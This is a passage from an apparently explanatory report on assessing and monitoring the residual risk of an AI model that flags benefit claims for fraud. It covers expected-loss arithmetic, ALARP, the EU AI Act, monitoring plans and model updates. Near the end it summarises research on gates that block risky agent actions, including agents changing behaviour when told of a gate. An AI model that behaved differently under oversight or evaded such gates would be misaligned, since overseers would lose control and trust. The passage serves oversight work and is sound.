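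van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, make a related distinction between uncertainties and unknowns. They write about robots that keep learning after people start using them, so designers can't know in advance what the robots will learn or where people will put them. Imagining scenarios helps only so much, because nobody knows how likely each scenario is. The benefits model doesn't keep learning, so most of its unknowns are just questions that nobody has looked into. The office could count the applicants with two part-time jobs in an afternoon.

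The assessment should therefore mark each important claim as measured, judged without a measurement, or unexamined. Judgement without measurement is legitimate, and the 2011 bank guidance accepted that some uncertainty can only be assessed qualitatively. But the reviewer should say who made the judgement and what it is based on. The assessment can't list questions that nobody has thought of, but the reviewer can record who looked for hazards, by what method and for how long, so that the official can judge how thorough the search was.

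### Deferring a system that nobody understands well enough

Some organisations refuse to proceed while important questions remain open. The Australian Department of Finance defers deployment where residual risk is "uncertain or insufficiently understood" until it can mitigate the risks appropriately, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*. It also refuses any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards.

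The rule requires understanding the risk rather than the model. An opaque model could pass if its failures were well measured. A model that is easy to understand could still fail if nobody knew what happened to the people it flagged. This seems the right requirement. It also makes not knowing the risk a reason to wait, whereas Canada's questionnaire gives a department a lower risk score when it doesn't know the answer.

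The rule probably does little harm at the Department of Finance, which uses AI for work such as drafting emails and analysing data, and doesn't use it for administrative decisions or fraud detection. If the department puts off a drafting tool for six months, its staff can keep writing emails themselves. Delay can do more harm in a hospital, where putting off a good sepsis model means missing patients the model would have identified.

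Suppose the benefits office's old way of picking files leads to 150 wrongful suspensions a year, and the office hasn't yet run its seeded tests. If caseworkers would wrongly uphold 10% of the model's false flags, the model would reduce the number to 112, and a three-month delay would cost 9.5 extra wrongful suspensions on average. If they would uphold 25%, the model would raise the number to 280, and three months of use would add 32.5. Considering only honest claimants, the office should wait if the chance that the share is 25% rather than 10% is more than

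9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 32.5) ≈ 23%

Without a test, an official could hardly be confident that the chance is lower than that. The case for waiting is stronger still if the office would take more than three months after launch to discover the problem. The case is weaker if the old method is worse than the office thinks, so there is good reason to measure the old method too.

A rule like this can also be abused. Staff who want a system approved have a reason to describe an open question as a low risk, and managers who dislike a system can keep asking for more evidence. The department's statement sets no time limit on a deferral. The benefits office could reduce both problems by writing down which question is holding up the decision, who will answer it and by what date.

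The office could also delay only the suspensions. For three months, caseworkers could review the model's flags and record which payments they would suspend, while the payment system kept paying everyone. Investigators would then check a sample of those decisions. The office would lose some money to false claims, but it would learn how often its caseworkers are wrong before any honest claimant went without rent money.

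## Deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable

Once the investigators have finished checking, the accepting official needs an *acceptance criterion* to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This is a written statement of how much remaining risk the office will tolerate, preferably dated before anyone has seen the results. Standards leave the content of the criterion to the organisation. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, the standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels.

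Organisations use several methods to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and these can produce different answers from the same facts. The most common method is to rate each risk on a grid.

### Risk matrices and composite scores

A *risk matrix* has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score determines how seriously the organisation takes it. Suppose the benefits office scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. For likelihood, 10 to 99 cases a year score 3, and 100 to 1,000 score 4. For severity, losing two to four weeks of payments scores 3, and losing more than four but under twelve scores 4.

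| Entry in the matrix | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Weeks of payments lost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 suspensions of 6 weeks | 4 | 4 | 16 | 672 |
| 280 suspensions of 6 weeks | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1,680 |
| 900 suspensions of 3.5 weeks | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3,150 |
| 70 suspensions of 6 weeks, in one district of four | 3 | 4 | 12 | 420 |

The first two entries get the same score, although the second causes two and a half times the loss. The 900 shorter suspensions cause the largest loss in the table but score lower than either. As the last row shows, staff could reduce a score without helping anyone by listing the 280 suspensions as four separate risks, one for each district, which turns a single 16 into four 12s.

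Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described errors of this kind in 2008. He warned that matrices can be worse than useless when, as is common, the frequent harms are mild and the rare ones severe. Multiplying the scores adds to the error because they are only ranks, and a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. A matrix is still a reasonable way to choose which of forty unsafe actions to study first, but it is a poor basis for the final decision, particularly once the office has actual counts.

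In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a composite risk score that covers 29 groups of technical weakness and draws on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. The score multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for context, governance, technical exposure, conditions of use and residual risk. They argue that without numbers nobody can tell whether a chatbot that invents answers is more dangerous than a recommendation system whose accuracy is drifting. An organisation with hundreds of systems and three reviewers does need some way to rank the systems.

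But in a single score, a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. The office might improve its score by keeping better records even if just as many people lost their rent money. Incident records are also weak evidence of likelihood, because they don't show how often similar systems ran without an incident. Srivastava rejects composite scores altogether. Assessors using that scheme never multiply ratings or put a price on harms such as lost dignity to add them to financial losses.

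### The expected loss

The office can now put numbers into Srivastava's decomposition, in which the expected loss is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure becomes harm, times the severity of the harm. For one application, with caseworkers wrongly upholding 10% of false flags and suspensions lasting six weeks, it is

0.028 × 0.10 × 6 weeks = 0.0168 weeks

For 40,000 applications, this comes to 672 person-weeks a year. The middle factor is the uncertain one, and the seeded tests gave three values for it.

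| Share of false flags wrongly upheld | Wrongful suspensions a year | Person-weeks without payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, the result of the ordinary test | 112 | 672 |
| 19%, the upper bound from that test | 213 | about 1,280 |
| 25%, the result of the busy-week test | 280 | 1,680 |

Srivastava wants the official to receive the upper bound, or an explicit statement that it is unknown, so that a missing estimate is never mistaken for zero risk. The framework is still untested, and Srivastava proposes seven hypotheses for others to check.

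The expected loss can also be small even when a disaster is possible. Suppose a faulty payroll feed makes the model flag 4,000 honest claimants in one week, and overloaded caseworkers uphold a quarter of the flags. A thousand people would lose 6,000 weeks of payments in total. If this has a 1% chance of happening in any year, it adds only 60 person-weeks to the expected annual loss. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario for every serious harm, without a probability, and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. The office could limit the payment system to ten suspensions a day. That would hold the first week's total to 50 and give someone time to notice the fault. The limit would rarely interfere with ordinary work, since the office normally suspends two or three people a day.

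### Comparison with the present process

Is 672 person-weeks a lot? The present way of picking files wrongly suspends 150 people a year, which is more than the best estimate for the model (112) but less than the upper bound (213). The two processes do equal harm when caseworkers wrongly uphold

150 ÷ 1,120 ≈ 13.4%

of the model's false flags. A limit of 15%, which might have seemed strict before anyone did this sum, would allow 168 wrongful suspensions and make claimants worse off.

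More test files would narrow the range. Roughly 300 false flags would bring the upper bound just below the break-even point if the measured share stays at 10%. If caseworkers wrongly upheld 30 of 300 false flags in a new seeded test, the upper bound would fall to about 13.3%.

That leaves no margin for chance variation, though. Even if the true share is exactly 10%, the chance that caseworkers uphold 30 or fewer of 300 is only about 55%. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the office would need nearly 600 cases. At 20 minutes a file, 300 cases take 100 hours and 600 take 200. That is a lot of work for an office with 1,600 real flags a year, but far less than the harm at stake.

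The figure for the present process is also uncertain. Suppose the office now suspends 600 people a year, and investigators rechecked 100 of those cases and found 25 mistakes. That gives the estimate of 150 mistaken suspensions a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 101 to 208. If the true number is near the bottom of that range, the model would be slightly worse than the present process, even if the best estimate of the model's mistakes is correct.

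### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk can be smaller than the present one and still be needlessly large. The British legal principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*) addresses this. Safety engineers usually picture it as three zones. Nobody may run a risk in the top zone, whatever the benefit. Risks in the bottom zone are so small that they need no further work. In the middle zone, an organisation may run a risk only if it has taken every precaution except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

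Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), maps these zones onto the AI Act, with prohibited uses in the top zone, high-risk systems in the middle and minimal-risk systems at the bottom. The match is loose, because the Act sorts systems by type of use, while the ALARP zones depend on the size of a particular risk. The benefits model would be in the same legal category whether it led to five wrongful suspensions a year or five hundred.

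To apply ALARP, the office has to list the precautions it hasn't taken, such as having a second reader check every proposed suspension. Caseworkers propose about 592 a year, 480 of them correct and 112 wrong, so a second 20-minute check would take 197 hours. Suppose a second reader working alone would miss 20% of the false flags. The same confusing payslip could mislead both readers, so the office can't simply multiply the caseworkers' 10% miss rate by 20% and expect only 22 wrongful suspensions. Without evidence that the two readers' mistakes are independent, Srivastava allows only the conclusion that both would miss between 0% and 10% of the false flags. The second check might prevent all 112 wrongful suspensions or none, so the office has to test the two readers together.

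If the test showed that the second reader caught half of the first one's errors, the check would prevent 56 wrongful suspensions and take about 3.5 hours of staff time for each. Few people would call that disproportionate when the alternative is a household going six weeks without money. Adding a third reader who caught a tenth of the remaining errors would take about 32 hours for each suspension prevented. That is a closer call, but under ALARP a safeguard can be rejected only if the effort is *grossly* disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so the third reader should probably be added.

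Correcting mistakes faster may be a cheaper precaution. If the office restored wrongly stopped payments within one week, the loss would fall from 672 person-weeks to 112, even if neither the model nor the caseworkers improved.

However, none of these precautions depends on the model. A second reader and faster corrections would also help people whom the present process wrongly suspends. If the office counts them only on the model's side of the comparison, it will credit the model with improvements that the office could have made years ago.

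### "Judged to be acceptable" in the AI Act

European lawyers disagree about whether a provider may weigh costs and benefits in this way when it judges residual risk under Article 9. The drafting history gives each side some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The European Parliament wanted residual risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and wanted providers to weigh precautions against the system's benefits. The final text, on the European Commission's page, replaces "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", but also omits Parliament's "reasonably" and its reference to benefits. "Reasonably" still appears two paragraphs earlier, where the article limits the provider's duty to risks it can reasonably mitigate.

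Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued for reasonableness while the drafts were still under negotiation. They cite medical devices, where the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The standard-setters then clarified that, in Europe, manufacturers had to reduce every risk without considering economics. The bodies that certify devices reported that this left them unsure where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. A rule that forbids people to consider cost can lead them to consider it in secret, where nobody outside the company can question the result.

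Under a reasonableness test, as in the law of negligence, the provider would openly weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it reduces the system's usefulness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compare this with speed limits. A limit of 5 km an hour would prevent many deaths, but hardly anyone wants it. They also note that reasonableness can be the stricter standard, because a provider might have done everything technically feasible and still have a system whose risks are too high for the good it does.

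One objection to weighing residual risk against benefits is that people's rights shouldn't depend on how much others gain from infringing them. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, ask how a software firm is supposed to decide what level of residual risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the difficulty to the kind of risk. An engineer can measure how often a brake fails, but there is no comparable measure of how much unfairness is too much. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the duty to reach an acceptable residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights", although it aims to explain the Act rather than dismiss it.

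A calculation supports the objection. Suppose each false claim the model finds saves the office €3,000, and the office values the harm of a six-week wrongful suspension at €1,500. Finding 480 false claims saves €1.44 million, which equals the harm of 960 wrongful suspensions. Anyone who compared only these totals would approve the model even if caseworkers wrongly upheld 85% of its false flags.

A defender of reasonableness would object to this comparison and first weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents. At €40 an hour, the second reader costs about €7,900 and prevents €84,000 of harm, so a provider who omitted this precaution would fail the test however much the model saved. This reply works for cheap precautions, but it doesn't justify the harm that some people still suffer after the office has taken every precaution worth its cost. The only justification left for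 that harm is the benefit to everyone else.

*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) cites Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any limit on a right to be proportionate and to respect the essence of that right. Proportionality involves weighing, so the Charter allows some trade-offs. But a limit must also be necessary, and large savings don't make a wrongful suspension necessary if the office could have found the same false claims by gentler means. The best reading of Article 9 of the AI Act may be that a provider can consider cost when choosing among precautions but can't use the system's overall benefits to excuse a serious violation of someone's rights. No court has settled this, and the wording would allow a more lenient reading.

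Gasiola, Cen and Zufall argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act itself already balances harm to rights against a system's purpose. For example, it bans emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it there for medical or safety reasons. They favour putting severity first. They also warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers choose how to measure their own risks. The software company could truthfully say that its model leads to a wrongful suspension in 0.28% of applications, 7% of flags, or 10% of flags on honest people. All three figures describe the same 112 people, and the company would probably advertise the 0.28% because it looks the smallest.

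But the company's judgement doesn't bind the benefits office. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Gill-Pedro (2025) argues that a public body may examine a system more strictly than Article 27 requires and may reject it to protect rights. On this view, a provider couldn't challenge the rejection under the EU's free-movement rules, even if its product met every requirement for sale.

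### Outright prohibitions

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some uses of AI however low their estimated risk. These include systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or poverty. They also include social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics when the rating leads to harm in an unrelated part of their lives, or harm out of proportion to what they did. The flagging model, which compares an application with benefit records, is probably not social scoring. It would come much closer if the software company added data on unpaid library fines or quarrels with neighbours.

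An advantage of a prohibition is that nobody can get around it with a favourable estimate. Srivastava applies this idea to an organisation's own rules. Nobody may trade a categorical prohibition for a business benefit, and an official may not approve full deployment until evidence shows that the system complies. For instance, the benefits office could decide that the assistant must never stop a payment by itself. The reviewer would then check whether the assistant is technically able to stop one, and wouldn't need to estimate how often it might.

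The disadvantage of a prohibition is that it applies to every case, whatever the circumstances. If all suspensions of payments before an appeal were banned, every honest claimant would be protected, but the office would also have to keep paying people who made false claims. Prohibitions make most sense when the harm is grave or irreversible, or when the office doesn't trust itself to weigh the matter fairly.

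### Limited, justified and open to revision

ALARP and cost-benefit tests are mostly about how much risk remains. In October 2026 van Lier and colleagues argued that the amount alone can't make a residual risk acceptable. In their view, the risk must be limited and justified to the public, and the judgement that it is acceptable must remain open to revision. They developed these conditions for autonomous robots and haven't tested them on real decisions, but none of the conditions is specific to robots.

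A risk is *limited* if the harm has credible bounds. As well as likelihood and severity, van Lier and colleagues consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while a catastrophic one may be intolerable even if unlikely.

They also ask whether small risks add up. An honest applicant's chance of a wrongful suspension in a given year is 112 ÷ 39,200, or about 0.29%, which sounds negligible. Suppose the applicant renews every year for ten years and also deals with four other agencies that run similar systems. That makes fifty exposures. If they are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension is

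1 − (1 − 0.0029)⁵⁰ ≈ 13%

The errors of the five agencies' models are probably not independent. If one model flags an application because of irregular working hours, the other four may do the same. Fewer people would then suffer a wrongful suspension than if the errors were independent, but some of them would suffer it repeatedly. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the overall residual risk as well as each separate hazard, which helps within one system. It doesn't require anyone to add up the risks from all five agencies, so the benefits office would have to ask the other four about theirs.

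The second condition, *justification*, concerns who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. Van Lier and colleagues point out that people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, so acceptance doesn't show that a risk is acceptable. Benefit claimants lack alternatives because they can't apply to a competing office. Taxpayers get the savings and the fraud team gets the credit, while an honest claimant who loses six weeks' money gains almost nothing.

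The total number of people harmed can also fall while harm to one group rises. Suppose that 8 of the 150 people whom the present process wrongly suspends belong to the small language community from the fairness test. If the model does flag 6% of the community's 1,960 honest applicants, and caseworkers wrongly uphold 10% of those flags, about 12 of them would lose money each year. The total would fall from 150 to 112, but the community's share of it would double. The office might still go ahead, but it could not justify the decision to those 12 people by pointing to the lower total. It could offer them quick repayment, compensation for late fees and a say in how the system works.

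The third condition is the easiest to accept and perhaps the easiest to neglect. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it hot enough to burn children's hands. An official who approves the model should write down which facts the decision depends on, such as the six-week delay, so that a later official can tell when the decision no longer holds.

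### The people who are investigated and cleared

So far, the calculation has left out most of the people whom the model wrongly flags. If caseworkers wrongly uphold 112 of the 1,120 false flags, they clear the other 1,008. These people keep their payments, so the 672 person-weeks do not include them. But many of them will have received a letter saying that the office is investigating them, and will have had 14 days to find their payslips and bank statements.

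If each person spends three hours on this, the total is about 3,000 hours a year, more than one and a half full-time jobs, and the office doesn't pay for any of it. The effects of fear are harder to estimate than this time. Fear may lead some people to give up a benefit they are entitled to. If 2% of the people caseworkers clear didn't renew their claim, about 20 people would go without payments. Over a year they would lose roughly 1,050 person-weeks of payments, more than the total lost through all 112 wrongful suspensions, and no record would show that anything had gone wrong.

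The 2% is an assumption, but the office could check it by comparing the renewal rate of people cleared by an investigation with that of similar people who were not investigated. The present process also investigates honest people, so the office should make the same comparison for both processes. If the burden is large, caseworkers could check a file against existing records first and write to the claimant only if a doubt remained.

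### Refusal, a pilot or approval with conditions

The accepting official has three realistic choices. They could refuse the model and keep the present process, run a six-month pilot limited to a tenth of applications, or approve the model for all applications with conditions, such as a second reader. The table gives the expected number of wrongful suspensions in the first year, depending on the share of false flags that caseworkers uphold.

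| Decision | At 10% | At 19% | At 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse and keep the present process | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Pilot on a tenth of applications for six months | 148 | 153 | 157 |
| Approve without conditions | 112 | 213 | 280 |
| Approve with a second reader who catches half the errors | 56 | 106 | 140 |

The office hasn't yet tested a second reader, though approval with one seems the best option because it leaves fewer than 150 errors even in the worst case. If a second reader did catch half the errors, adding one to the present process would presumably reduce its errors to about 75. The official would then be comparing 75 with 56, 106 or 140, and would still need to know the true share.

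The pilot would cause about seven extra wrongful suspensions at worst. It would produce only about 56 false flags, too few to settle the question on their own. It would mainly be useful for showing things a seeded test can't, such as how claimants respond to the letter and how long corrections take.

Srivastava's rules would forbid both full approval and this pilot. The official may deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate or stop, but may not fully deploy a system while a claim about a serious harm is unresolved. A restricted use must include a proven control that keeps the harm from reaching people, and a cap on the number of applications only reduces the harm. The rules also require someone other than the business owner to approve a high-consequence system, which would exclude the head of fraud investigations. These rules may be too strict where the present process is much worse than the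 new one, since waiting also harms people. In the benefits office, the two processes differ little and the missing evidence is easy to get, so there is little reason to break the rules.

The office can run the pilot with suspensions switched off for the model's flags, so that no honest claimant loses money because of it. During the same months, it can put 300 seeded false flags through the queue, and a separate set with the second reader in place. Before the pilot starts, the official should sign a rule for interpreting the result. If caseworkers uphold 30 or fewer of the 300, the upper bound is below the break-even point, and the official can approve the model with a daily limit on suspensions, quick repayment and any second check that the test has shown to be worthwhile. If they uphold 51 or more, the evidence shows the model would do more harm than the present process, and the official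 should refuse it unless the office can fix the checks and retest them.

A result between 31 and 50 would be inconclusive. The rule should specify in advance what happens in that case, because by then the office will have spent money on the model and someone will want to accept 38 as close enough. The safest default is to keep the present process, with the second reader if it works, until a larger test is conclusive.

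## Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal after approval

Suppose the larger test is conclusive and the official approves the model. The test covered one version of the model, one year's applicants, and the current caseworkers at their current workload, so the approval can't sensibly cover more than that. It should name the version and the use, and give an end date. Under Srivastava's rules, an expired approval counts as no approval, and an approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the most worrying uses and a year for the mildest, but these periods are illustrations and weren't derived from data.

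The end date matters even if nobody changes the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually make an unchanged medical model less accurate.

### Four kinds of change

Let X be the details on an application and Y whether the claim is false. The cases that the model meets follow

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

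and either factor can change. *Data drift* is a change in P(X), the mix of people or data. For example, a payroll feed might switch from monthly to weekly figures, so that the model reads a week's wage as a month's. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between the details and the truth. Suppose the office raises its savings limit, and 60 of the 480 false claims that the model finds become honest ones. The applications look the same and the model still flags 1,600 of them, but false flags rise from 1,120 to 1,180.

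The model can also change, sometimes without notice, if the software company updates it under the same name. Finally, caseworkers may change how they use it, for example by reading flagged files less carefully after a year without complaints.

| What changed | What reveals it | What misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People or data | Weekly counts of incomes, blank fields and flags | Rerunning saved files |
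| Relation between details and truth | Investigators' findings on recent files | Counts of applications and flags |
| Model | Rerunning the same saved files every night | Seeded tests that use old flags |
| Caseworkers' behaviour | New seeded tests, time spent per file | Any test of the model alone |

Rerunning the saved files takes little effort and helps to locate a problem. If the model's results on 200 old files stay the same while the number of new flags doubles, the cause is probably a change in the applicants or the data feed. The assistant's output can vary between runs, so the office would have to run each file several times and compare the spread of results.

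Some changes are known in advance, so monitoring does not have to detect them. For example, the office knows when its savings limit will rise, and can retest the model on files that investigators have judged under the new rule.

### A monitoring plan

There is little settled guidance on how to monitor an AI system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners lacked trusted standards, didn't know how large a deviation should trigger action, and were unsure what to do once they found one. Data on true outcomes was often late, expensive or unavailable. Changes in how people use a system came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean researchers have neglected them.

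The benefits office could start with a plan like this.

| Signal | When the office knows | Alarm level | Who acts, and how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved files, rerun nightly | Next morning | Any changed result | The system manager holds back new flags until the company explains |
| Number of flags | Same day | Twice the figure for the same week last year | The duty manager stops suspensions |
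| Share of flags upheld | End of the month | Above 45%, against a normal 37% | The reviewer reads a sample of files |
| 30 suspensions rechecked each month | Six weeks later | 10 or more mistakes | The accepting official adds a second reader or stops suspensions |
| Seeded test of 60 false flags | Each quarter | 12 or more wrongly upheld | The accepting official cuts the daily workload and orders a retest |
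| 400 random unflagged files | End of the year | 8 or more false claims | The company investigates what the model misses |

An alarm level is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. When caseworkers wrongly uphold 10% of false flags, 112 of the year's 592 suspensions are mistakes, so a monthly sample of 30 contains between five and six mistakes on average. About 4% of samples contain ten or more, enough to set off the alarm, so there is a false alarm roughly every two years. If the share of false flags upheld rises to 25%, the alarm has a 72% chance of going off in a given month and a 92% chance within two months. Sampling is therefore a far better way to detect the rise than waiting for a couple of extra appeals.

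Rechecking a sample of suspensions is still slow. A problem that begins on 1 March affects a full month of suspensions before the sample is complete, and the rechecks take another six weeks. By mid-May the office will have wrongly suspended about 35 more people than usual. The share of flags upheld would rise sooner, from 37% to about 48%, but it would also rise if more people were making false claims. The office should therefore use that share to decide where to investigate, and rely on the rechecks to determine what happened.

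Srivastava separates detecting harm from preventing it. Under some simplifying assumptions, monitoring prevents a share

d × t × c

of the harm, where d is the chance that the office detects a failure, t the chance that it then acts in time, and c the chance that acting in time contains the failure. The monthly rechecks take as long as the suspensions last, so t is close to zero and they protect only later claimants. If investigators instead checked half of all suspensions within two days and caught nine mistakes in ten, d would be 0.45. With t at 0.9 and c at 1, the checks would spare about 45 of the 112 people.

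One of Srivastava's default rules is to stop a system, pending review, after any serious completed harm. The benefits office expects about two wrongful suspensions a week even when the model is working normally, so under this rule it would probably have to switch the model off within days. The rule suits harms that the office has decided must never happen, such as the assistant stopping a payment by itself. For harms that the official has knowingly accepted at some rate, the plan needs a limit on that rate.

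### Evidence that expires

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) describes how, when something changes, an office that carries on as before may rely on outdated evidence, while one that repeats every test discards good work and redoes checks that the change didn't affect. Srivastava proposes a register that gives each piece of evidence a version, a review date, an expiry date where needed, and a list of the parts of the system it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects.

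| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

A person must confirm that evidence marked *review* still holds. Evidence marked *retest* can support the existing approval until a deadline, but can't support a new decision or a wider use. *Invalid* evidence supports nothing, and the official must reconsider any approval that relied on it. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs retesting after any change bigger than a patch, so that there is less incentive to leave the list blank.

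*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a stricter version for engineering work. Engineers may reuse evidence only if the list of its dependencies is complete and none of them has changed, so an unknown dependency blocks reuse. For instance, a new compiler would invalidate earlier test results for the software built with it, but not the approval of the requirements.

Both schemes depend on people listing the right dependencies. In Srivastava's, someone must also judge the size of a change, and the software company has a reason to call its update minor. The office can check by rerunning its saved files and counting how many flags change. Ten patches can also add up to a major change. Srivastava acknowledges this problem and leaves each organisation to set its own limit. Nobody has yet shown that such a register is workable for a large organisation, but managing without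 one is getting harder too. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that structured safety arguments traditionally assume a fairly stable system, whereas the prompts, tools and models in an AI agent can change faster than people can update the argument by hand.

### The vendor replaces the model

Suppose the software company replaces the benefits model with a better one and the caseworkers' procedure does not change. The office's register might then contain these results.

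| Evidence | Dependence on the model | After the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-flag rate, overall and by group | Critical | Invalid |
| Share of false claims missed | Critical | Invalid |
| Seeded test of caseworkers | Moderate | Retest |
| Time taken to restore a payment | Slight | Review |
| Block on suspensions until the mail room has scanned every letter | None | Stands |
| 150 wrongful suspensions a year under the old way of picking files | None | Stands |

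The seeded test depends on the model, because it measured how caseworkers handle the old model's mistakes. It is the easiest item to list wrongly as independent of the model, since the caseworkers, screens and rules are the same.

Suppose 520 of the old model's 1,120 false flags were easy to dismiss, and caseworkers wrongly upheld 2% of them. The other 600 were hard, and caseworkers upheld 17%. That makes about 112 wrongful suspensions. The new model also flags 1,600 files but finds 520 false claims instead of 480, so it produces only 1,080 false flags. It has mostly stopped making the obvious mistakes, however, and 880 of its false flags are hard ones. If caseworkers perform as before on each kind, they will wrongly suspend about

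200 × 0.02 + 880 × 0.17 ≈ 154 people.

The model is more accurate and the procedure hasn't changed, but 42 additional honest people lose money. The total is slightly higher than the 150 under the old way of picking files.

The office can find this out before the switch. It runs the new model on last year's applications and finds, say, that both models flag 1,100 files and the new model alone flags another 500. Caseworkers have already checked the 1,100, but nobody has checked the 500, so investigators examine a random 150 of them, which takes about 50 hours. The office then puts the false flags among those 150 through a new seeded test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison between versions, with dated evidence that staff can trace back to the earlier version. The office should keep the old model running until the results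 are in, which it can do only if the contract requires the company to keep that model available.

### Changes to AI agents

In an agent such as the proposed assistant, a change at one step can alter everything that follows. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) works out how much an organisation can learn about a change from its existing logs. Its main example is a *gate*, a rule that blocks any action that a second model scores as too risky.

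The method replays each logged run under the new rule. If the rule would have allowed every action, the log already contains the outcome. If the rule would have ended the run, the log contains any harm up to that point, and the organisation declares in advance how it values a stopped task. The difficult case is a gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again, because the log has no record of what the agent would have done next. The overall chance of harm is then

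h + m × p

where h is the share of runs with harm that the log settles, m the share that it leaves open, and p the unknown chance of harm in those. With no further evidence, p could be anything from 0 to 1. To estimate it, Zhao and colleagues restored a saved copy of the agent's workspace from just before the refusal and ran only the rest of the task.

The test used a log of 7,200 runs in which agents typed commands on an isolated computer, and "harm" meant breaking a stated policy. A gate was approved only if the 95% upper bound on the harm rate was 25% or less and the 95% lower bound on the task success rate was 37% or more.

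| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, with the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with the reruns and live | Decline | Approve |

The log alone wasn't enough to make either decision. The reruns led to the correct decision in both cases and used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to do the same, although the researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards. Treating each refusal as the end of the task puts gate 1's harm at just under 24.5%, and gate 1 would have been wrongly approved if that figure had been taken at face value.

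The log also needs to show when harm occurred, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a gate would have acted soon enough to prevent it. In one set of 300 runs, the lowest limit on harm that researchers could certify was 6.4% when they had data on timing and 15.9% when they didn't. The benefits office should therefore log when the assistant sends each email or places each hold, as well as how the case ended.

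The method did not work for a change of model. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, while the old one reproduced them all. If the maker of the assistant's language model releases a new version, the office should expect to test it from the beginning. Replay is also reliable only if everything else stays the same, so the old logs become misleading if the maker updates a model without notice and keeps its name. The agent must also be unaware of the change. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, it abandoned more tasks than they had predicted from the logs.

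The agents all came from one family of fairly small models, worked in two simulated settings and weren't trying to evade oversight. The percentages won't apply to a benefits office, but sorting logged runs into three groups should still work there.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators face the same problem, because a manufacturer that needs a new review for every update may prefer not to improve its device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

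*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan doesn't cover new intended uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or a device that learns by itself. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training, and do no worse than the old version in any subgroup.

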